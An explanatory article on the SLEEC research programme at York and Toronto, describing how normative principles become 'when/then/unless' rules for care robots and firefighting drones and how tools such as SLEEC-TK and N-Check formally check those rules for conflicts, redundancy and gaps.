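# SLEEC rules for autonomous agents: the research of the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Resilience

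## The York research programme and how it turns principles into rules

SLEEC rules are concrete requirements on how a robot or other autonomous agent behaves, each of the form "when this happens, do that". The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, the kinds of norm from which people derive the rules. Since about 2022, researchers at the University of York have been developing a method for writing SLEEC rules and checking them by computer, and a group at the University of Toronto has joined them in the checking. The problem they started from is that codes of ethics for AI ask developers to respect autonomy, protect privacy and avoid harm, but don't specify what a robot should do. For example, someone using a robot that helps frail people get dressed at home might ask it to open the curtains while they are half undressed. The robot's designers must have decided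 beforehand whether it obeys, and the principles conflict, because respecting the person's autonomy favours opening the curtains while protecting their privacy favours keeping them closed.

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, show how wide the gap is by following a single norm, dignity in adult care, through all five kinds. As a social norm, dignity means respecting a person's identity, and a robot might act on it by using the title the person prefers, such as Professor or Rabbi. English care regulations make privacy part of dignity, so the robot keeps sensitive information confidential unless the user permits otherwise. For ethical reasons, the robot lets people make their own tea if they have said they would rather, and for empathetic reasons it leaves doors open so that they can move about. For cultural reasons,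 it helps with religious vestments during dressing. Townsend and colleagues leave the borders between the kinds loose. An intrusion on privacy may cause embarrassment in one setting and break a statute in another, and a designer can use the labels mainly as a reminder to check for both.

### The Node in Resilience

The work grew out of the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Resilience. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, paid for several "nodes", each on one aspect of trust in autonomous systems, and funded the one at York under grant EP/V026747/1. The University of York's *£3M awarded to interdisciplinary project to improve socio-technical resilience and trustworthiness* (2020) puts the award at over £3 million and the start at 1 November 2020, with 13 investigators and seven postdoctoral researchers across York, Sheffield, Lancaster, Southampton and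 the Open University. The principal investigator is Radu Calinescu, a York computer scientist. "Resilience" here covers more than surviving faults, because Calinescu wanted systems that can also deal with unforeseen situations while respecting people's norms. The project is also called REASON, and the University of Southampton's *REsilient Autonomous SOcio-cyber-physical ageNts (REASON)* adds the aim that an agent should come with compelling evidence that its decisions meet both its technical goals and its SLEEC ones. This aim helps to explain why so much of the later research concerns proof and checking.

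The team combines computer science and law. The tutors for Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues' *ASE 2023 Tutorial, Luxembourg* (2023) included Sinem Getir Yaman, Ana Cavalcanti and Calinescu from York's computer science department and Beverley Townsend from its law school. Townsend leads on law and ethics. Cavalcanti works on formal methods, the mathematical specification and checking of software, and their use in robotics. Pedro Ribeiro works with Getir Yaman and Cavalcanti on the formal language and its tools, and Colin Paterson is Townsend's first co-author on the 2022 paper. The main researchers on the Toronto side are Marsha Chechik, Nick Feng and Lina Marsso, who has since moved to Polytechnique Montréal.

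Townsend and colleagues' 2022 paper covers how to turn principles into rules in ordinary English. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2025) covers how to write those rules in a formal language and check agents against them. Feng, Marsso and colleagues at York and Toronto wrote *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, which won a distinguished paper award, and *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024). The most recent overview is *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026), a tutorial for the May 2026 Formal Methods symposium in Japan. It combines the steps into one method and uses the dressing robot again to test it.

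### Five stages from a principle to a rule

The 2022 process has five stages, all carried out by people with a stake in the robot, such as users, carers, clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and engineers. The dressing robot is the running example. It handles clothing, tracks the user's limbs with cameras, takes and answers spoken orders, and can open and close the curtains or call a remote support team. The user wears a smart watch that detects falls. Besides dressing the user, the robot monitors their wellbeing, much as a human carer would without being told.

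The first stage is choosing the principles. Townsend and colleagues begin with the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties with no fixed ranking. Ross listed seven: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), benevolence, self-improvement and justice. The group adds whatever principles the setting calls for, drawing on the law, custom, professional codes, AI ethics guidelines and the virtues of care. Its sources for custom include religious doctrine and the testimony of community leaders. A utilitarian would object that all of Ross's duties reduce to benevolence. Townsend and colleagues allow that this may be so, but the seven principles would still be true, though derived, and the longer list helps rule-writers miss as little as possible. For the dressing robot, they settle on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and privacy.

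In stage two, the group connects principles to things the robot can do. Nobody can program autonomy directly, so the group looks for proxies, which are actionable stand-ins for a principle. The proxies for autonomy are the user's assent and the user's instructions. Those for non-maleficence are physical and psychological well-being, and those for privacy are the user's personal space while partly clothed and the handling of personal data. Roboticists then list the robot's capabilities, and the stakeholders identify which proxies each one affects. Voice recognition lets the user give instructions, so it supports autonomy. The robot's voice can reassure the user, which the health professionals link to psychological health. Calls to support may use only sound, because the user may be undressed.

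The robot's capabilities also limit which rules it can follow. A rule about facial expressions is useless to a robot that cannot read them, although finding that such a rule is necessary may be a reason to add the feature. The choice of components matters too, since an infrared motion sensor raises fewer privacy worries than one that uses a camera. The mapping produces preliminary rules, which are short and have no exceptions. For example, if the robot cannot find a garment, it tells the user. If the user is distressed and fully dressed, the robot calls support by video. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.

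In stage three, the group examines each of these preliminary rules for concerns, meaning points at which following the rule could undermine a norm. Impact assessments like those data protection officers already carry out can help, as can a lawyer's reading of the regulations. The curtain rule respects autonomy, because the robot does what the user says, but the user is often undressed while a dressing robot is working, and open curtains expose the user to the street. The group keeps the rule and marks privacy as a concern.

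Stage four addresses the conflict between obeying the user and keeping the curtains shut. It adds a defeater, an "unless" clause that cancels a rule's response or replaces it with another. The first defeater for the curtain rule applies when the user is undressed. The robot then leaves the curtains closed and tells the user why. This improves privacy and explainability but reduces the user's autonomy.

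In stage five the group labels the rule by type (social, legal and so on), records whether its effect on each principle is good, bad or neutral and how severe it is, and sends the amended rule back to stage three. In the curtain example, the second review reveals a concern created by the first defeater. A user may become very upset if the robot refuses a plain instruction, and psychological harm counts under non-maleficence. Townsend and colleagues rate that harm as severe and add a second defeater to the first, so that the robot opens the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. Opening them then supports autonomy and helps prevent harm, but reduces privacy.

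The finished rule is a little odd given the principle it came from. The robot refuses to open the curtains for an undressed user who calmly asks for daylight, but opens them if the user becomes distraught. The privacy at stake is the user's own, and stage two used assent as the proxy for autonomy, yet the robot never asks whether the user minds. A further defeater could fix this, and the process allows for one. (Townsend and colleagues suggest another, for a room with the lights off at night, when open curtains expose nobody.) In discussing stage three, they also note that a robot that recognises emotions, as the distress clause requires, may have a duty under what was then the proposed EU AI Act to tell the user that it does so. The rule should therefore go through the process at least once more.

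### Defeasible reasoning, salience and empathy

People often draw conclusions by default and withdraw them when they learn more. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. The logics that model it are "non-monotonic", meaning that an extra premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Townsend and colleagues think moral principles work the same way. Each of Ross's duties gives a pro tanto reason, one that counts in favour of an action without settling whether to do it. A user's instruction to open the curtains is a reason to open them, and it remains one when the user is undressed, but there is then also a reason to keep them closed.

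They distinguish two ways in which a reason can fail. A contrary reason may outweigh it, as the user's state of undress does here, or something may break the link between the reason and the conclusion, as it would if the voice that asked for the curtains had come from the television. Both defeaters in the curtain rule are of the first kind. The example does not discuss the second kind, which seems just as important for a machine that depends on microphones and cameras.

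Ross's list has no ranking, so stakeholders still have to decide which reason takes priority. They do this by judging what Townsend and colleagues call salience, the importance of a principle in a particular setting. Privacy is salient for a robot that works with half-dressed people, and the order might be quite different for a program that approves loans. Stakeholders do not need a common scale to measure privacy against distress. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Townsend and colleagues ask them to compare how far each value would be advanced or set back in the case at hand, which is a narrower question than whether privacy matters more than autonomy in general. This is a plausible description of how sensible people decide. It also means that the stakeholders make the moral decision in their discussion, and that the five stages organise and record that decision without testing whether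 it was right. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge this when they insist that applying a principle is never mechanical. They add that working out a rule will sometimes lead people to revise the principle itself.

Social, legal, ethical and cultural norms are overlapping bodies of expectation, whereas empathy is a human capacity, the sensitivity to whether things are going well or badly for somebody else. Because empathy depends on imagination, Townsend and colleagues ask it of the people who design and program the robot and do not propose to build it into the robot. Designers and programmers have to picture what it is like to stand undressed in front of a robot that refuses a request. The robot can still follow rules that an empathetic person wrote, such as leaving doors open for someone who walks with difficulty, but norms of transparency may forbid it to feign care for a user who could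 believe the care was real.

### Incomplete lists and lasting disagreement

Townsend and colleagues accept the objection that a method that handles exceptions by listing them will never have a complete list. They cite Alan Turing, who remarked in 1950 that nobody can produce rules to cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and the philosopher John Horty, who doubted that anyone could even formulate a moral rule with all its qualifications built in, let alone learn it. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who belong to an opposing school, hold that a principle can be complete if it refers in general terms to all the relevant defeaters. That may be good philosophy, but it is little help to a programmer, who would still have to specify the defeaters.

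The 2022 paper replies that the aim should be a finite list that people can always extend, not a complete one. Such a list is enough, provided that people have a way of noticing new exceptions and a sensible place to stop. The group uses its judgement to decide when to stop refining, which it does when it is reasonably obvious that nothing relevant remains to be added, or when another round would not change its confidence.

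This works well for human beings, who can use their judgement to spot an exception when it arises. A robot in somebody's bedroom has only the list produced at the workshop. When it meets a case that no clause covers, it follows the default, and the list grows only if someone hears about the incident and reconvenes the group. The stopping rule also depends on the group's confidence, and a group whose members share a blind spot will be confident early. The reply therefore defends the process as a way of improving rules over time, but it does not measure how good the rules are when the robot starts work. Townsend and colleagues call the paper a proof of concept and do not claim to provide such a measure.

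The stakeholders may also never agree. A carer may think that privacy should take priority even over preventing distress, and the user's family may think the reverse. The researchers hold that dialogue makes the outcome legitimate, but that nobody can know in advance whether it will bring agreement. It may reveal a deeper disagreement than anyone had suspected. The group can always write down where it agrees and use that to state exactly where it does not. The task is then to identify the unresolved conflicts and adopt a policy on how to proceed, though people may have to live with some moral conflicts. Letting the machine decide would not help, because the losing side would then dispute the machine's authority instead of the original question.

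That last argument is a good one, and it does not depend on how clever the machine is. The rest leaves the engineer with a problem, because people can leave a question open, but a robot told to "open the curtains" must either open them or leave them shut, and leaving them shut favours one side. Someone therefore has to set the default for cases in which the group failed to agree. The curtain example does not address this problem, because its imagined stakeholders settle both trade-offs.

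### A medication refusal on a decision ladder

In the curtain case, the defeaters came up in conversation. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) look for them more systematically in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, using a decision ladder, a diagram that human factors researchers use to map how people make decisions at work. The ladder is based on Jens Rasmussen's division of human performance into three levels. Skilled behaviour is automatic, like braking. Rule-based behaviour applies a stored rule to a situation the person recognises. Knowledge-based behaviour means weighing options against goals when no stored rule fits. The left side of the ladder goes up from an alert, through the available information, to a diagnosis of the situation. At the top, people compare options with goals, and the right side goes down through tasks and procedures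 to an action. Experts often cross from the left side to the right without going to the top.

In this case, a care robot reminds a user to take a medicine and the user refuses. A timer starts the process at the skill level. The robot registers the refusal and identifies whether the medicine is critical to health, like insulin, or not, like a vitamin tablet. At the top of the ladder, the goals of preventing harm and respecting autonomy conflict. Townsend and colleagues reserve this part of the ladder for people, so the stakeholders choose in advance and the robot only carries out their choice. This ladder has two ways down instead of the usual one. If the medicine is critical, preventing harm comes first, and otherwise autonomy does.

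They then ask what further information would change the answer in each case. For critical medicines, the answer depends on urgency, since some doses can wait. For the others, it depends on repetition, because one missed vitamin matters little but a long run of refusals may justify a call. Urgency and repetition each become a defeater, which turns the two branches into four.

| Medicine | Circumstance | What the robot does |
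|---|---|---|
| Critical | Urgent, such as an asthma inhaler | Gives the medicine and calls support at once |
| Critical | Less urgent, such as an antibiotic | Stands off for two hours, then gives it and calls support |
| Not critical | An ordinary refusal | Does not give it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical | The tenth refusal in a row | Calls support and resets the count |

The diagram gives the group specific places to look for defeaters, which open discussion does not. There may be one wherever a new piece of information would split a diagnosis in two. To keep the choice at the top fair, Townsend and colleagues suggest that stakeholders choose as if behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be the nurse or the patient. They cite experimental evidence that people who reason this way give more weight to whoever is worst off. The rule form "when A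 then B unless C" could also be written "if A and not C, then B". They kept the "unless" on the advice of lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and because it stays readable when there are many exceptions.

The example is hypothetical, and Townsend and colleagues leave interviewing stakeholders to future work. The four rules therefore show the form an answer would take, but no panel of nurses or patients has endorsed them, and such a panel would probably change their content. The first rule has the robot give medicine to a person who has just refused it, and the ladder has no step for checking whether that person is in a fit state to refuse, which a nurse would surely want to know. Townsend and colleagues mention the user's emotional and cognitive state only as a complication that might arise in other applications.

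The English rules also do not fully match the encoded versions printed later in the same paper, which are written in the formal language York developed for the purpose. In English, the second rule covers critical medicines of "moderate" or "low" urgency, but the encoded exception applies only when urgency is below medium. A critical medicine of medium urgency therefore falls under the default, which allows the robot one minute. The English rule also requires the robot to wait two hours before acting, while the encoded one requires it to act within two hours, so a robot that gave the antibiotic straight away would break the first and satisfy the second.

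## The rule language and the search for conflicting or redundant pairs

The meaning of the medication rules changed between English and code, and someone reading only the English would not have noticed. The SLEEC language gives each rule a single meaning that a computer can work out. Getir Yaman and colleagues set out its grammar in about twenty lines. A specification lists what the agent can sense and do, then gives the rules.

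### Events, measures and the words of a rule

The running example is a firefighting drone, which looks for a fire at a warehouse, reports its position to a human operator and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. Its list contains events, measures and constants. An event happens at an instant, such as the battery running critically low (BatteryCritical), the operator switching on the camera (CameraStart), or the drone sounding its alarm (SoundAlarm) or flying back to base (GoHome). A measure is a value the agent can read at any time, such as a yes or no (personNearby), a number (temperature) or a step on an ordered scale (windSpeed, which is light, moderate or strong). A constant, written in capitals, is a setting such as ALARM_DEADLINE, which developers can leave blank until they know the hardware or the user's preferences.

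Some measures are much more reliable than others. A thermometer gives the temperature directly, whereas a robot has to infer a user's distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. The language treats both as facts, although the York group plans to add probabilities.

In a rule, "when" introduces the trigger event, to which the writer may add a condition on the measures, and "then" introduces the response. "Within" sets a time limit, and "otherwise" gives a fallback if the limit passes. "Not" forbids an event for a stated time. Two of the drone's rules use all of these words:

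```
when CameraStart and personNearby
  then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds otherwise GoHome

when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes
```

The alarm warns bystanders that the drone is filming them. If the loudspeaker is broken, the drone leaves. The five-minute ban keeps a drone with a loud alarm away from its base, where the operators may be.

"Unless" introduces a defeater. The curtain rule, which went through two rounds of objections in English, looks like this:

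```
when CurtainOpenRqt then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds
  unless userUnderDressed then RefuseRequest within 30 seconds
  unless userDistressed > medium then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds
```

When more than one defeater holds, as when a user is both undressed and distressed, the last one that holds decides the response. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) call it the outermost defeater in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. The robot therefore has 30 seconds to refuse a calm user who is undressed, and 60 seconds to open the curtains for a distressed user. If the last defeater that holds has no response of its own, the rule requires nothing.

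Ordinary logic does not supply this ordering. In some formalisations, "unless" means "or", and *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that this makes a chain of defeaters ambiguous, because p ∨ q ∨ r is not equivalent to (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r). Let p mean that the curtains are open, q that the user is undressed and r that the user is distressed. A robot that keeps the curtains shut for a calm, undressed user satisfies the first formula but violates the second. Neither formula requires the robot to open them for a user who is both undressed and distressed, although that is the purpose of the second defeater.

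The ordering can still surprise a rule-writer, because a later defeater applies whether or not the earlier one does. Another drone rule is "when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35". Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the temperature clause is there because a nearby fire matters more than a bystander's privacy. But the clause also cancels the alarm when the temperature is above 35 and nobody is near. A writer who wants the clause to cancel only the flight home has to put curly brackets around "GoHome unless temperature > 35".

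### What a rule does over time

The York tools translate each rule into tock-CSP, in which a process is a pattern of events that may happen, and each "tock" marks one unit of time. The tools use one tock per second. A trace is a record of what has happened so far, listing events, readings and tocks in order. The translation of a rule r has the form

r = Trigger ; Monitoring ; r

where the semicolon means "and then". During Trigger the rule is waiting, and the events in its response may happen freely. When the trigger event occurs, the process reads any measures in the condition immediately, with no tock allowed in between. If the condition is false, the process goes back to waiting. Otherwise Monitoring begins. It reads the measures in the defeaters, again before any time can pass, picks the response and enforces it. Then the rule starts again.

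How a response is enforced depends on its form. In the table, E is an event, d is a number of tocks, R is another response, and Skip means the process has finished.

| Response | In tock-CSP | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| E | E → Skip | Any amount of time may pass before E |
| E within d | d ◀ (E → Skip) | At most d tocks may pass before E |
| E within d otherwise R | (E → Skip) △d R | If E has not happened after d tocks, R takes over |
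| not E within d | Wait(d) | Only time may pass, for d tocks |

The first row shows why the deadlines matter. An agent can wait forever without breaking a rule that has no deadline, because waiting for any length of time is a permitted trace.

The translation also exposes two gaps in the curtain rule. First, the stakeholders added the distress clause because a refusal might upset the user, but the process checks for distress only at the moment of the request. A user who becomes distressed after the refusal has to ask again before the clause can help. Second, once the robot has refused, the rule returns to its waiting state, which does not restrict the response events, so the robot could open the curtains a second later. A writer could add a rule that forbids opening them for ten minutes after a refusal, but it would conflict with the distress clause if the user asked again while distressed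 during that time.

Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because the same translation can be used to compare rules with one another and to check an agent's design against them. They thought first-order logic would have suited only the comparison and temporal logic only the design check. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) argue for a simpler method, translating SLEEC rules into classical logic so that a standard logic-programming system can derive a robot's obligations from a set of observations.

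### Conflicts and the two kinds of deadlock

To test a pair of rules, the tool runs their processes in parallel. An event that appears in both rules can happen only when both processes allow it, so the tool skips pairs with no event in common. An extra process stores the value of each measure, such as whether the user is dressed, and passes the same value to both rules.

Call the combined process P. By the definition that Getir Yaman and colleagues give, the rules are conflict free if and only if, whatever has happened so far, P can still go on to do something besides let time pass. In symbols:

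∀ t₁ ∈ traces(P) ∃ t₂ ∈ traces(P after t₁) such that t₂ contains an event other than tock

Here "P after t₁" is what remains of P once the events in t₁ have happened. A pair can fail this test through a deadlock, in which no event can happen, or a timed deadlock, in which only tock can happen.

The drone supplies a deadlock. One of its rules protects the battery: "when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25 then GoHome within 1 minute". If there is no sign of fire nearby, the drone should save itself for later work. The alarm rule forbids GoHome for five minutes after SoundAlarm. Each rule is sensible alone, and GoHome is the only event they share. The model checker FDR, which searches the possible traces, returned this counterexample:

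1. The battery becomes critical, and the temperature reads 20 degrees.
2. Thirteen tocks pass.
3. The drone sounds its alarm.
4. Another 47 tocks pass.

At second 60, the battery rule allows no further tock until the drone goes home, but the alarm rule blocks GoHome until second 313. Time therefore cannot advance in the model, and a real drone would break one of the rules whatever it did next.

The drone could have avoided this dead end by flying home in the first thirteen seconds. The definition is strict and counts a pair as conflicting if a dead end is reachable, even if a well-designed agent would avoid it. That strictness is justified here because the drone cannot always obey both rules. If the alarm sounds first and the battery becomes critical within the next four minutes, the order to go home expires before the ban does.

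The care robot in the overview by Calinescu and colleagues has a conflict with more at stake. It must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If it finds somebody on the floor who does not assent to a call, it must not call during the next four minutes. If the smoke alarm goes off early in those four minutes, the robot must call before the ban ends. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, but the robot may still have to wait most of a minute before calling during a fire.

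Timed deadlock is harder to see. In one example, two rules respond to BatteryCritical, and both normally require CameraStart. The first requires GoHome instead if a person is nearby, and SoundAlarm if the temperature is above 35. The second swaps these two responses. FDR found a deadlock when a person is nearby and the temperature is 33, because the first rule then requires GoHome and the second requires SoundAlarm. Neither response has a deadline, so time can pass indefinitely, but neither event can happen.

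This happens because, in the translation, an active rule blocks every event in its vocabulary that it does not call for at that moment. Both rules mention GoHome and SoundAlarm, so each blocks the event that the other requires. This is reasonable when the responses are true alternatives, like opening the curtains and refusing to open them. It is less convincing for the drone, which could satisfy both rules by sounding its alarm on the way home. The same feature makes the alarm rule stricter than it looks. While the rule's five minutes are running, its process allows only tocks, so on a literal reading it also forbids a second alarm. People therefore still need to check whether the two responses in each reported conflict exclude each other.

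### Redundant rules

Two rules that do not conflict may still duplicate each other. Rule r₂ is redundant with respect to r₁ if r₂ allows everything that r₁ allows, because r₂ then adds no restriction. Getir Yaman and colleagues define this for conflict-free rules:

∀ t₁ ∈ traces(r₁) ∃ t₂ ∈ traces(r₂) such that t₁ ↾ α(r₁) = t₂ ↾ α(r₁)

The set α(r₁) contains the events that r₁ uses, and the symbol ↾ removes everything else from a trace. The tocks must also stay, because deadlines would have no effect without them. The definition also requires the two traces to record the same values for r₁'s measures at each event.

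For example, one drone rule requires an alarm when the camera starts near a person, and another requires the same alarm within two seconds. The first rule is redundant because every trace that satisfies the second also satisfies the first.

Removing a redundant rule makes later checks quicker, but it can lose information. Suppose the looser rule came from a statute and the stricter one from an ethicist. If the group deletes the looser rule and somebody later relaxes the stricter one, the legal duty disappears from the specification without anyone deciding to drop it. Getir Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that redundant rules can help stakeholders see what follows from the other rules, so there is reason to keep a record of them.

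The test compares two rules at a time, so it also misses any rule that is made redundant only by several others in combination. Finding such rules requires examining the whole set together.

### The rules that five experts wrote

To try out the language and the checks, Getir Yaman and colleagues recruited five experts, whose fields included law, ethics, psychology and engineering. The experts first wrote rules separately for the drone and the dressing robot, then met to negotiate. To get a wider range of rules, the researchers encouraged them to imagine abilities the two machines did not yet have. The researchers also added some rules of their own.

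| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules added by the researchers | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after repair | 9 | 16 |

The experts reviewed every reported pair in a session of about two hours and agreed that all were real faults. They and the researchers also searched the rules by hand for faults the tool had missed, and the paper mentions none.

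Most of the faults came from overlap between the experts' rules. The drone could do only a few things, so most of the experts had written similar rules for it. The group removed most of the redundancies by deleting five rules. It also deleted two conflicting rules, split another in two and made the names consistent. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's abilities, so the group deleted one rule from each of those pairs.

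These results are good evidence that the tool can clean up a document written by five people, which is useful work that is tedious to do by hand. They are weaker evidence that it finds conflicts between values, such as privacy and safety, since few of the reported faults seem to have been of that kind. Agreeing on a shared vocabulary before writing the rules might have prevented many of the faults.

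The experts found the language intuitive, but they had to change some of their rules to fit it. They had to replace phrases like "in a few minutes" with exact times, and they could not write a permanent prohibition, because "not" requires a time limit. The researchers require the limit because an unlimited ban would permanently disable one of the agent's capabilities, though for some norms a lawyer would want such a ban.

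The experts also could not ask for two events in one response, so some of their rules use a combined event, such as InformBystanderAndSprayWater. The checker, FDR, treats event names only as labels and does not link this event to SprayWater. It would therefore not detect a conflict between a rule that banned spraying and one that required informing and spraying. The curtain rule has a similar gap. In the English version, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why, but the formal version contains only RefuseRequest, and the engineers have to know that refusing includes an explanation.

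### From SLEECVAL to SLEEC-TK

Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues built the first tool for these checks, SLEECVAL, as an extension to the programming environment Eclipse, and described it in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (2023). It combined an editor with an automatic translation into tock-CSP, and it reported conflicts as errors and redundancies as warnings. The rule language was still changing, and one of the 2023 examples forbids opening the curtains for an undressed user without setting a time limit on the prohibition, which the later grammar requires.

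SLEEC-TK replaced it in 2024. *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a revised translation that handles large problems better and a new component that checks an agent's design against the rules. When a user saves a specification, the toolkit writes one file with the translated rules, another with the checks for each pair, and a third in which the user can set ranges for numerical measures. FDR needs those ranges because it can search only a finite number of cases. They should be chosen with some care, since a temperature range that stopped at 35 would leave a defeater for temperatures above 35 untested. By April 2024 the group had used SLEEC-TK to process 199 rules from seven specifications.

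Eight people, including lawyers, philosophers and roboticists, tried SLEECVAL. They liked the editor but wanted clearer messages than a raw list of events and tocks. The five experts in the later study also asked for explanations of what caused a conflict. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) responds to these requests with a tool that passes the counterexamples to a language model, which explains them in plain English and suggests repairs.

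### How the running time grows

SLEECVAL checked nine rules for the dressing robot in under 30 seconds and seven for the drone in under 70 seconds, on an ordinary MacBook. From these times, Getir Yaman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that checking even 100 to 200 rules should take no more than tens of minutes.

The later study tested this more thoroughly. Getir Yaman and colleagues took sets of 5, 10, 15 and 21 rules for the dressing robot and made versions of each with all the deadlines two, four and eight times as long, giving 16 sets in total. They ran these on a server with two tebibytes of memory and stopped any analysis that took more than six hours. The 21 rules form 210 possible pairs, but only 49 shared events and needed checking.

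| Deadlines | Longest time for both checks |
|---|---|
| As the rules stated them | 2,300 seconds (about 38 minutes) |
| Twice as long | 5,517 seconds (about an hour and a half) |
| Four times as long | 19,123 seconds (over five hours) |
| Eight times as long | 2,485 seconds for the three smaller sets; the largest did not finish |

With the original deadlines, 21 rules took up to 38 minutes on a powerful server, so the 2023 estimate for 100 to 200 rules on a laptop looks far too low. The time to find conflicts grew roughly in proportion to the number of rule pairs. The time to find redundancies grew exponentially and was about 2 to 20 times longer, because FDR has to compare two processes instead of searching one for dead ends.

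Long deadlines require a lot of computation because the tool lets the measures change at every tock, so each extra second multiplies the situations that FDR has to check. This affects care robots, whose rules often cover hours or days. The two-hour limit in the medication rule is 7,200 tocks, and a very long ban, the obvious substitute for a permanent prohibition, would need many more.

Getir Yaman and colleagues consider the times acceptable for a check that developers run before deployment, and note that separate computers could check different pairs at the same time. They also propose a coarser clock, with a tock as long as the greatest common factor of the two rules' time limits. For limits of one minute and two hours, this would reduce 7,200 tocks to 120. It would help much less for limits of seven seconds and two hours. The tools in the study did not yet include the coarser clock.

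## Checking a whole set of rules with logic and language models

Comparing rules two at a time can hide how the whole set behaves. Take three rules about an action P and two events, E and F, each of which happens once:

```
when E then P within 10 minutes
when E then not P within 5 minutes
when F then not P within 8 minutes
```

Suppose F comes four minutes after E. An agent can still obey any two of the rules. It can obey the first and second by doing P after the fifth minute, the first and third by doing P before F, and the second and third by never doing P. But it cannot obey all three, because the second and third together forbid P for the first twelve minutes after E, and the first requires it within ten. The same conflict arises whenever F comes between two and five minutes after E.

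SLEEC-TK would still report the first and third rules, because its strict test covers an agent that delays P until F arrives. But someone who saw only that report could reasonably say that the agent should do P immediately, which the second rule forbids.

Feng and colleagues designed a method called N-Check to examine all the rules at once. Their program for it is LEGOS-SLEEC.

### From rules to a formula

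N-Check first normalises the rules by turning each defeater into an ordinary condition. The rule "when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed" becomes "when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes". If a defeater has its own response, N-Check adds a second rule for when the defeater's condition holds.

It then translates the rules into FOL*, first-order logic with quantifiers over relational objects. A relational object is a record with named attributes. Each occurrence of an event is an object with a time, and each reading of the measures is an object with a time and a value for every measure. The curtain rule becomes:

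∀ r : OpenCurtainRequest. (∃ m : Measures. m.time = r.time ∧ ¬m.underDressed) ⇒ ∃ c : OpenCurtain. r.time ≤ c.time ≤ r.time + 30

In other words, the curtains open within 30 minutes after every request made while the user is dressed. The formula represents times as numbers, so long deadlines do not slow this check down as they do the tock-CSP check.

A satisfiability checker, or solver, searches for events and readings that make a formula true. If it succeeds, it returns them as a trace. If no such trace exists, it produces a proof of that. Given the three opening rules, with E at minute 0 and F at minute 4, it would find no trace that satisfies all three, but it would find one for any two of them.

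### Five faults and five queries

Two of the five faults depend on what people want from the agent, so N-Check needs information besides the rules. Stakeholders write down the agent's purposes, which the rules should leave possible, and their own concerns, which the rules should prevent.

| Fault | What N-Check gives the solver | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict: triggering rule r always leads to a broken rule | All the rules, and a statement that r's trigger occurs | No solution |
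| Situational conflict: triggering r leads to a broken rule in some circumstances | A description of a history that breaks no rule but leaves r's response blocked | A solution |
| Redundancy: the other rules already impose r | All the other rules, and the negation of r | No solution |
| Over-restrictiveness: the rules exclude a purpose | All the rules, and the purpose | No solution |
| Insufficiency: the rules permit a concern | All the rules, and the concern | A solution |

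In symbols, the redundancy query for a rule r is (Rules \ {r}) ∧ ¬r. Suppose a second rule requires the robot to signal as soon as a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of signalling. The negation of the first rule holds when a dressed user asks and then waits more than 30 minutes. No trace can include this and satisfy the other two rules, so the first rule is redundant. A pairwise check would miss this because the redundancy depends on both of the other rules. If the third rule allowed 40 minutes, the first would no longer be redundant.

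Feng and colleagues illustrate over-restrictiveness with a robot whose purpose is to stay with a fallen user for at least half an hour. One rule requires it to call support within 10 minutes of the fall, and another requires it to leave within 15 minutes of the call. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can't follow both rules and achieve its purpose.

A concern has the same logical form as a purpose, so only the stakeholders' label determines whether a solution is good or bad. Feng and colleagues treat a dressed user's request to open the curtains as a privacy concern in one example and as desirable behaviour in another, apparently by mistake. The check for insufficiency also cannot find a harm that nobody listed. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) approach elicitation more systematically in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering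 Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*. They model human values as goals, alongside the system's functional goals, and derive the SLEEC rules from them, with a medical body sensor network as their case study.

Situational conflicts are the hardest to find. One exists when every continuation of some history breaks at least one rule, and a solver that searches for one working trace cannot easily establish that every continuation fails. N-Check uses a simpler test, searching for a moment when one rule requires an event by a deadline and another, with no alternative left, forbids that event at least until the deadline.

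Every conflict this test finds is real, but the test misses some. Suppose A requires B within five hours, B requires C within five hours, and D forbids C for ten hours. If A and D happen together, the agent cannot avoid breaking a rule. The test misses this conflict because no rule forbids B, and the conflict over C appears only once B has happened. Feng and colleagues call such conflicts transitive and leave their detection to future work.

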